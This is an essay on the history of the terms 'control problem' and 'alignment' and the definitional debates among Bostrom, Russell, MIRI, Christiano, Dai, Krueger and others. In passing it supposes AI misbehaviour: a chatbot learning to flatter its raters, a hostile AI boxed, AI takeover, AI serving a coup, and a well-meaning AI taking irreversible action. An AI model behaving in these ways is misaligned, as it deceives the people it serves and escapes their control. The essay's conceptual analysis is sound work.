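*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an October 2019 essay, connects the phrase to this older tradition through Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. According to the essay, each generation since the 1940s has rediscovered Wiener's problem and proposed nearly the same remedies: better understanding what people are telling the machine to do, predicting what could go wrong, and limiting the damage. Wiener often referred to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house by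 following its orders. In this sense, the control problem includes giving a machine the right instructions, which MIRI would have called part of alignment.

Russell also used "control" for a cooperative method. In the preface to *Human Compatible*, he defines the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". The definition sounds domineering, but the machines he recommends let people switch them off because they are unsure what people want. Anyone worried about coercion could still quote the definition as proof that "control" is adversarial.

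People speak of controlling an aircraft and also of controlling a prisoner. Readers probably think of the first meaning if they see an AI as a device, and the second if they see it as somebody with plans. Neither meaning fits advanced AI well, because it is a device that may make plans about the people operating it. It is therefore reasonable to predict that "control" will sound hostile to some readers, but that does not mean the researchers who used the word misunderstood their subject.

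### Suggestive names

"Alignment" has connotations too. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the AI researcher Alex Turner discussed the general problem of suggestive names. He took the idea from an old memo about AI programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". Programmers who use such a name assume that the program does what they still have to show it does. The memo recommends using a name like "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone can be persuaded that this part of the program understands anything.

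Turner applied this test to the language of AI risk. His examples do not include "control" or "alignment", but it works on them too. In the table below, the first two rows are based on his examples and the last two extend the test.

| Word | What a listener may assume | A plainer description |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward" | The system wants it | A signal that reinforces some of the system's behaviour during training |
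| "Agent" | The system has a will of its own | A program trained by reinforcement learning |
| "Control problem" | The machine is an enemy | How a project can ensure that its AI does not harm the project's interests |
| "Aligned" (Christiano's sense) | The system is on our side and will do good | The system is trying to do what its operator wants |

A company might train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers and announce that the chatbot is now "better aligned". In Christiano's sense, this is a claim about what the chatbot is trying to do. The word "aligned" makes it easy to overlook that the company may have shown only that people prefer the chatbot's answers, which would also be true if it had learned to flatter them.

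Christiano had noticed a similar risk in 2018, while discussing Yudkowsky's definition of AI alignment as the whole task of getting good outcomes from advanced AI. He suggested that people might be giving the field a suggestive name and then defining it as whatever is important, "smuggling in the connotation" that pointing an AI in the right direction is what matters. He also rejected "AI motivation" as a name for his own narrower problem, partly because people would think it treated machines as human, and he considered "alignment" only slightly better in that respect.

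Turner thought that much of the case for accidents with advanced AI depended on subtle word games, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to them. Several readers agreed that many terms were suggestive but disagreed that much of the case depended on them. One took a well-known argument for AI risk that uses the word "reward", replaced the word with a description of what had caused reinforcement in training, and said that the argument still worked. Turner thought that the argument did rely on the word, so this test can help people find where they disagree but doesn't settle who is right.

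Another reader recommended criticizing arguments rather than language. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, and he didn't want to have to prove each time that he wasn't talking about a machine's inner life. Turner answered that he decides people are confused only after he has talked to them and found mistakes in their reasoning that match their words. By that standard, a critic of "control" would need to find researchers who had reasoned badly because of the word. Yudkowsky's article gives no such case, and Christiano's method hardly changed when he dropped the word.

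### Which misunderstanding costs more

Someone who prefers "alignment" can accept that every name has connotations but argue that some are more harmful than others. A stranger who hears "the control problem" may imagine an evil robot and dismiss the subject, or decide that a power switch is enough, as some of Bostrom's reviewers did. They are more likely to ask what the machine is trying to do if they hear "alignment" instead. Defining "control" carefully helps, but readers then have to keep setting aside the ordinary meaning. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one person described keeping in mind both a charitable guess at what a speaker means by a loaded term and what they would mean by it themselves. They found this nearly impossible when tired.

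The connotation argument is strongest when it is about outsiders, because a new field has to persuade them and the argument then doesn't require any researcher to have been confused. It still depends on a guess about how outsiders hear "control" and "alignment". A commenter in the early discussion of names posted a poll on which one sounded best, but that was on a forum about AI risk, whose regulars were not outsiders.

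The word "alignment" can also mislead people into leaving out safeguards that a system needs, because they wrongly believe it is on their side. If "control" makes them picture a hostile machine that isn't there, they may install safeguards they don't need. In 2014, when the main difficulty was getting researchers to take the subject seriously, a name that made them dismiss it was probably the greater risk. False reassurance matters more once companies are selling AI systems and describing them as aligned.

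## What "alignment" came to cover and leave out

A company that calls its system aligned could mean several different things, because the people who adopted the word between 2014 and 2018 did not agree on a definition. Counting the term that "alignment" was supposed to replace, five definitions cover most of the range:

- Bostrom's control problem is how a project can ensure that the superintelligence it builds does not harm the project's interests.
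- Russell's value alignment means making a machine's objective match human values or preferences.
- MIRI, in December 2014, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".
- On Arbital, Yudkowsky defined AI alignment as the whole research topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world".
- Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

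Yudkowsky's definition is the broadest. He treated the word "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea still under debate, so people who disagree about which outcomes are good will also disagree about what counts as alignment.

### Five test cases

The definitions give different answers in simple cases:

- A hostile AI is in a box that it cannot get out of.
- A well-meaning assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.
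- An AI faithfully does what a malicious operator wants.
- A well-meaning AI, under pressure from a competitor, makes a binding bargain that turns out to be disastrous for its operator.
- Engineers make an AI better at predicting the world and change nothing else about it.

For the first four cases, "yes" in the table means the system's makers have solved the problem as defined. For the last case, it means the engineers were working on it. "Depends" means the wording allows either answer.

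| Case | Bostrom | Russell | MIRI, 2014 | Arbital | Christiano, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI in a secure box | Yes | No | No | Depends | No |
| Misjudged preference | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Malicious operator | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Disastrous bargain | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | Yes |
| Better prediction | No | Depends | No | Depends | No |

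Boxing an AI is a clear success only by Bostrom's definition, which requires just that the AI not harm the project. Arbital's definition also requires that running the AI lead to something good, so a boxed AI that gives useful answers might meet it, but an idle one would not.

Christiano counts an assistant that buys the wrong fruit as aligned because it is trying to help. The mistake is too trivial to be the kind of harm Bostrom had in mind. Russell's formulations give different answers. MIRI quotes him as saying that AI systems' actions should be "well-aligned with what human beings want", and buying the wrong fruit fails that test. But in his group's 2016 game, the robot's payoff is the human's reward even while the robot is wrong about her preferences, so an assistant like that has the right objective and a mistaken belief. Under MIRI's definition, the assistant is aligned only if it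 can buy the wrong thing and still be pursuing good goals "reliably". On Arbital, alignment could be a matter of degree, and an AI was "totally aligned" only if it could assess the exact value of any outcome described to it, which this assistant cannot do.

The malicious operator is the same case as Bostrom's dictator, and by Christiano's definition the AI is aligned with its operator, whoever that is. The robot in Russell's game would also serve a malicious human, since she is the only human in the game, but Russell's 2014 phrase "human values" suggests more than one person's wishes. By the ordinary meaning of MIRI's words, the AI is not aligned, because its goals aren't beneficial. Christiano argued in 2018 that doing what the operator wants is itself a beneficial goal, though he was not discussing malicious operators.

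The disastrous bargain harms the project, but Bostrom described the control problem as a principal–agent problem, which usually involves a conflict of interest. Danaher's summary for IEET gives the example of a house buyer who hires an agent to look at houses. The agent wants a fee and may lie about how many they have visited. An agent who sincerely wanted to find the best house and then overpaid for it would be a bad negotiator but still loyal. By Russell's definition, the AI has the right objective and has simply made a mistake. Under MIRI's definition, the answer again depends on whether "reliably" covers competence as well as goals.

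Better prediction makes an AI more capable but doesn't help solve Bostrom's problem. For Russell, it could count as progress if the AI gets better at predicting what people prefer. Soares and Fallenstein excluded such general improvements from MIRI's agenda, which they limited to tools for designing aligned systems "in particular (as opposed to intelligent systems in general)". The Arbital cell was one of the main points disputed by Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography.

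Christiano read MIRI's definition roughly as if every "depends" in its column were a "yes", which would make the column identical to his own. Dai thought this reading was wrong.

### Dai's objection to the narrow sense

Dai and Christiano discussed the word "alignment" on an internet forum in the spring of 2018 and again later that year. Dai's first concern was that if Christiano wrote that many people favoured his approach to "alignment", readers who had learned the word from MIRI would think the approach was meant to solve many more problems than it was. Dai thought these readers probably outnumbered those who had learned the word from Christiano. Yudkowsky had just explained his own version on Sam Harris's popular podcast. Dai suggested that Christiano pick another term or add a disclaimer wherever he used this one. Christiano wrote his April post to clarify what he meant.

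When a forum reran that post, Rohin Shah of the *Alignment Newsletter* defended its approach as a useful way to divide the work. Researchers had usually tried to define the behaviour they wanted and then produce it. They could instead make an AI that is trying to help and then make it competent. Shah noted that people can be sincerely helpful without being able to define ideal behaviour, and thought that incompetence would probably cause smaller disasters than bad motives. He also acknowledged as drawbacks that the new division was informal and that researchers had done little work with it.

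Dai liked the division but objected to treating motivation as the urgent half. Some problems it moved into "competence" seemed crucial to him, including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation.

He was especially worried that a well-meaning AI might corrupt human values by accident. It could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or invent entertainments far more addictive than video games and social media. It might also sincerely try to help someone with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI could do any of these things and still be aligned by Christiano's definition.

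Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, but thought it was even further from alignment than other safety problems and deserved its own name. Even without AI, people's values would change in ways they might regret. He suggested that someone could reflect and mature in isolation, at their own pace, while aligned AI systems looked after their resources in the outside world.

Dai thought Christiano's description made the problem sound easier than it might be. Christiano had said that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how. Dai compared this to saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs evolve. Many mathematicians would say they want true beliefs. If there are also true answers about what people should value, an AI that only follows people's preferences might help them settle on the wrong values.

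### How much the disagreement mattered

Christiano roughly estimated the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 years of "subjective" time at more than one in three, and thought that misalignment would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent in that case. These figures imply an expected loss of about 6.7 percent (1/3 × 20 percent), or roughly 0.3 percent per year over the 20 years. He guessed that work on how values change was about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

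Dai thought that well-meaning and badly motivated AI posed comparable risks, each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived in that time. But he argued that the corruption of values was neglected even by Christiano's numbers. As far as Dai knew, nobody was working on it, while about 20 people were working full time on AI motivation. If one risk is a tenth as large as another, it should perhaps get a tenth as many researchers, which would be two.

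Christiano said a ratio of about ten to one felt right to him. So in practice they agreed that at least a couple of people should work on the problem that Christiano's definition left out, and he accepted that he should be careful not to discourage them.

### Christiano's objection to the broad sense

Christiano asked whether Arbital's definition of "alignment" covered making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions should lead to better outcomes. If it did, he thought the definition was useless, because it would not distinguish alignment from the rest of AI research. The definition might exclude prediction on the grounds that a "sufficiently advanced" AI already predicts well, but then someone would have to explain which other abilities and knowledge such an AI is assumed to have.

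Dai answered that "alignment" included some predictions, at least those that could lead to a catastrophe if the AI got them wrong. He pointed to an Arbital topic on how an AI can reason about other systems as intelligent as itself when it cannot work out exactly what they will do. He wanted "alignment" to include problems that AI makes much worse and problems that better AI design could help solve. This definition is narrower than Arbital's, but it would still cover many of the world's problems.

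In a later forum discussion, one participant suggested a better distinction, in which capabilities research puts harder results within an AI's reach, whereas alignment research makes the results more desirable at a given level of difficulty. Suppose a new medicine and a new poison are equally hard to design. Better prediction brings both within reach, so it is capabilities work. Getting the AI to design the medicine rather than the poison is alignment work. This distinction would exclude most improvements in prediction from alignment while keeping the emphasis on results, but people would still have to agree on which results are desirable.

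Years later, Christiano expanded on his objection. By Arbital's definition, he wrote, alignment includes all work on AI ethics that helps AI turn out well, as well as research that makes systems more capable, if that improves the outcome. Almost everyone who works on AI thinks their work does some good, so almost everyone could say they work on alignment. He thought researchers should name the problem they want to solve and then argue that it matters. Defining alignment as whatever really matters, he thought, invites arguments about what the word refers to.

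### Attempts to agree on a name

Dai proposed calling the broad subject "AI alignment" and Christiano's problem "AI motivation". Christiano answered that most existing uses of "alignment" would then have to change, and that when two meanings of a word are given separate names, the more common meaning should keep the word. He suggested calling the broad subject "beneficial AI" and the narrow one "alignment". Dai thought this was the best choice on the merits and would accept it if everyone could switch together. Christiano guessed that MIRI would dislike "beneficial AI" because it covered too much, the same complaint he had about Arbital's definition of alignment. They had no way to make other people switch, and the proposal was not adopted.

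Some of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "wants". Dai gave the example of an operator who misunderstands their own values and asks for something harmful. He thought an AI that tried to do what this operator wanted would meet Christiano's definition but not MIRI's. Christiano explained that by "what H wants" he meant an idealised, hard-to-define version of the operator's wishes, so adding "true" to "values" was only emphasis. Dai replied that in everyday speech both "wants" and "values" refer to what people currently think they want, and that readers would keep misunderstanding Christiano unless he added an adjective.

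### Which sense came first

Dai also argued that the broad definition should have priority because MIRI had used it first, but in 2018 he could not prove this because he did not know how to date the Arbital articles. Christiano answered that MIRI's December 2014 definition was practically the same as his own, and that MIRI usually described alignment as pointing an AI in the right direction. MIRI's 2017 Google talk, in which Soares spoke of aligning AI with "operators' goals", supports Christiano's reading.

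They returned to the question in February 2023. Christiano first said that the Arbital page was written well after he had renamed his blog. He then corrected himself, saying that the page was old but carried no date, and that the Internet Archive had not saved a copy until late 2017. Dai had a screenshot of an edit from January 2017 that already contained the broad definition. Christiano agreed that it was earlier than his own usage.

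Christiano conceded only the date, and still denied that "alignment" had clearly started with a broad meaning. He said that at most some people had used it broadly or vaguely. Dai had found other examples of the broad sense, including the definition in Christiano's own call for proposals, and was right that it was in use before Christiano's definition. But the oldest definition, MIRI's from 2014, is about a system's goals and fits neither sense exactly.

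### "Intent alignment" and "outcome alignment"

Christiano later started calling his narrower problem "intent alignment". Dai wrote in 2023 that Christiano had switched to this term after their discussion, but Christiano still used the word "alignment" in a December 2021 interview. When Filan asked him what alignment was, he answered that "a little bit more specifically" he meant intent alignment, the property that an AI is trying to do what people want.

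A MIRI staff member who had given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" in the same way suggested saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. Outcome alignment is MIRI's broad sense of the term, the technical work that makes running advanced AI turn out well.

These names do not remove all the ambiguity. Another forum user pointed out that an AI can either try to do something or succeed in doing it, and that the something can be what a person wants the AI to do or what the person's true goals require:

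| | What the person wants it to do | The person's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tries | Intent alignment | No agreed name |
| The AI succeeds | Outcome alignment, according to a reply | Outcome alignment, as the forum user had understood it |

Suppose someone asks for a cigarette but would, on reflection, prefer to quit smoking. An AI that fetches one belongs in the lower left cell but not the lower right. People can therefore use the term "outcome alignment" and still disagree about whether the AI should have fetched the cigarette.

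Christiano's definition of "intent alignment" is also inexact. It covers an AI that tries to do what its operator wants because it shares the operator's values, and one that tries only because the operator pays it. The paid AI may stop helping if somebody else offers more.

Another researcher thought the condition was both ill-defined and too weak to prevent a catastrophe. An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour could start from bad assumptions about how people behave and get their wishes entirely wrong. The researcher asked when this stops being a mistake about what people want and becomes the pursuit of something else. A well-meaning AI might also become convinced that it is living in a simulation and do something irreversible as a result. Someone replied that a disaster of this kind is possible but less likely than one caused by an AI with the wrong goals. That may be true,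 but it doesn't answer the researcher's question.

### Following instructions

Large language models gave "alignment" a more everyday meaning, as David Krueger describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026). OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a short list of fruits with their French names, end it with "apple" and an arrow, and expect the model to add "pomme". The model could translate, but users had to get it to do so indirectly, with prompts like this one.

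Engineers used alignment techniques to make language models act as if they wanted to follow instructions, which turned them into products that anyone could use. According to Krueger, AI researchers began to use "alignment" to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want. He thinks this loses an important distinction, since a model can fail to do what people want simply because it lacks the ability.

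Some people who worry about existential risk accuse the labs of misusing the word "alignment". One forum user expected nearly everyone outside the labs to agree that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better is work on capabilities. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand instructions makes it more capable, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. He added that alignment had never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone, and the five definitions support him.

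The charge is therefore weak as an account of what happened, at least where a lab is training a model to follow instructions it already understands, but it is stronger as a warning. A method that gets today's chatbots to follow instructions may not work on a system more capable than the people who judge its answers, and calling both tasks "alignment" makes it easy to assume that it will.

### Six problems under one name

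Peli Grietzer made a broader complaint in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute in February 2024. He listed six problems that various people call "the alignment problem":

1. Avoiding a takeover by AI agents
2. Making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
3. Making AI good at the tasks people give it
4. Ensuring that AI strengthens people's ability to run their own lives
5. Getting advanced AI to learn what humans value
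6. Ensuring that AI leads to good results for society in the long run

Bostrom's control problem is close to the first, Russell's value alignment to the fifth, and Arbital's definition to the sixth. The labs' everyday use of "alignment" is closest to the third. Christiano's problem is not on the list, although solving it would help with several of the others.

Grietzer objected to talking about a single problem because it hides people's theories about how the six are related. Many mainstream researchers regard progress on the third problem, reliable performance, as alignment work, while people who worry about takeover often dismiss it as capabilities research presented as safety. He thought both groups should say openly how they expect this progress to affect the risk of takeover.

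His main example was a view he associated with Russell's centre, CHAI, in the late 2010s. On this view, AI agents either share human values or have a motive to take over, so solving the fifth problem more or less solves the first and the sixth. Grietzer replied that people are considerate and helpful to their friends without knowing everything their friends care about. An AI may also learn what people value without caring about it. And many important systems will combine several AI models with ordinary software and human users, so there may be no single set of values to get right. One reader thought Grietzer had misunderstood the view and was attacking a weaker version of it.

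Another reader defended the broad label by comparing it to "ethics", which is a useful word even though it covers questions as different as how to allocate donated organs and whether moral claims can be true. This is a good defence of "alignment" as the name of a field. It works less well for claims about results, because people don't describe a result in ethics as solving ethics.

### Krueger's warning about false reassurance

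Krueger argues that the confusions around "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. One involves assurance, his term for being able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. Because engineers train an AI much as people train a dog with treats, its goals are hard to inspect. When a company calls a model aligned, he writes, it means that the company's own staff think the model is aligned but have no convincing proof.

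The word "alignment" also suggests a property that a system either has or lacks, although no AI has ever been perfectly aligned. Krueger thinks the real question is how aligned a system needs to be, and that nobody knows the answer.

He then distinguishes an AI that behaves as intended from one that acts in accordance with a person's values. Behaving as intended is enough for a translation app, which only has to translate when asked. But if people hand important decisions to an AI agent whose values differ slightly from theirs, they may not be able to take those decisions back. Researchers who call a system "pretty aligned" often mean only that it behaves as intended. Krueger calls such behavior "intent alignment", so even Christiano's more precise term now has a second meaning, about what an AI does instead of what it is trying to do.

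He also worries that methods that work today may fail on much more intelligent systems, especially if companies let AI design its successors. Another of his concerns is that an AI could be aligned with a company that cares about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. People who equate "solving alignment" with preventing catastrophe assume that such problems will not arise.

Krueger's examples all point in the direction he describes, but he chose them, and the ambiguity can also mislead people in other ways. Dai had warned in 2018 that it might make researchers seem to disagree more than they do. If one says alignment looks manageable and another says it looks hopeless, the first may mean Christiano's problem and the second Arbital's. Someone who cares only about whether an AI is trying to help could take the second remark as worse news than it is. Still, companies have a commercial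 reason to describe their products as aligned, so people are probably falsely reassured more often than falsely alarmed.

### The case for the broad sense

The MIRI staff member who distinguished the two kinds of alignment thinks researchers would need to coin a term for outcome alignment if they did not already have one. People want the research to lead to a good outcome, and a precise technical concept is only a proxy for that. Researchers who pursue the concept for its own sake may solve it and miss something else that causes a disaster. The staff member considers this more important now that superintelligence seems closer. There is also less need for a simple idea to persuade the public, because worries about AI disaster have become mainstream.

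Researchers who work only on an AI's motives have no particular reason to consider Dai's example of a well-meaning AI that gives people a wrong but persuasive moral argument, but they have to consider it if they ask what will happen when people run the AI. The broad sense of alignment also rules out some of the false reassurance that worries Krueger, since an AI that loyally helps carry out a coup has not produced a good outcome.

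But researchers can keep the outcome in mind without calling it "alignment". Christiano cared about the outcome too, and usually explained that he was working on one part of the problem. The broad sense is useful for deciding what to work on but almost unusable for reporting results. A researcher can test whether a model follows instructions, and perhaps one day whether it is trying to help, but nobody can show in advance that running it will turn out well.
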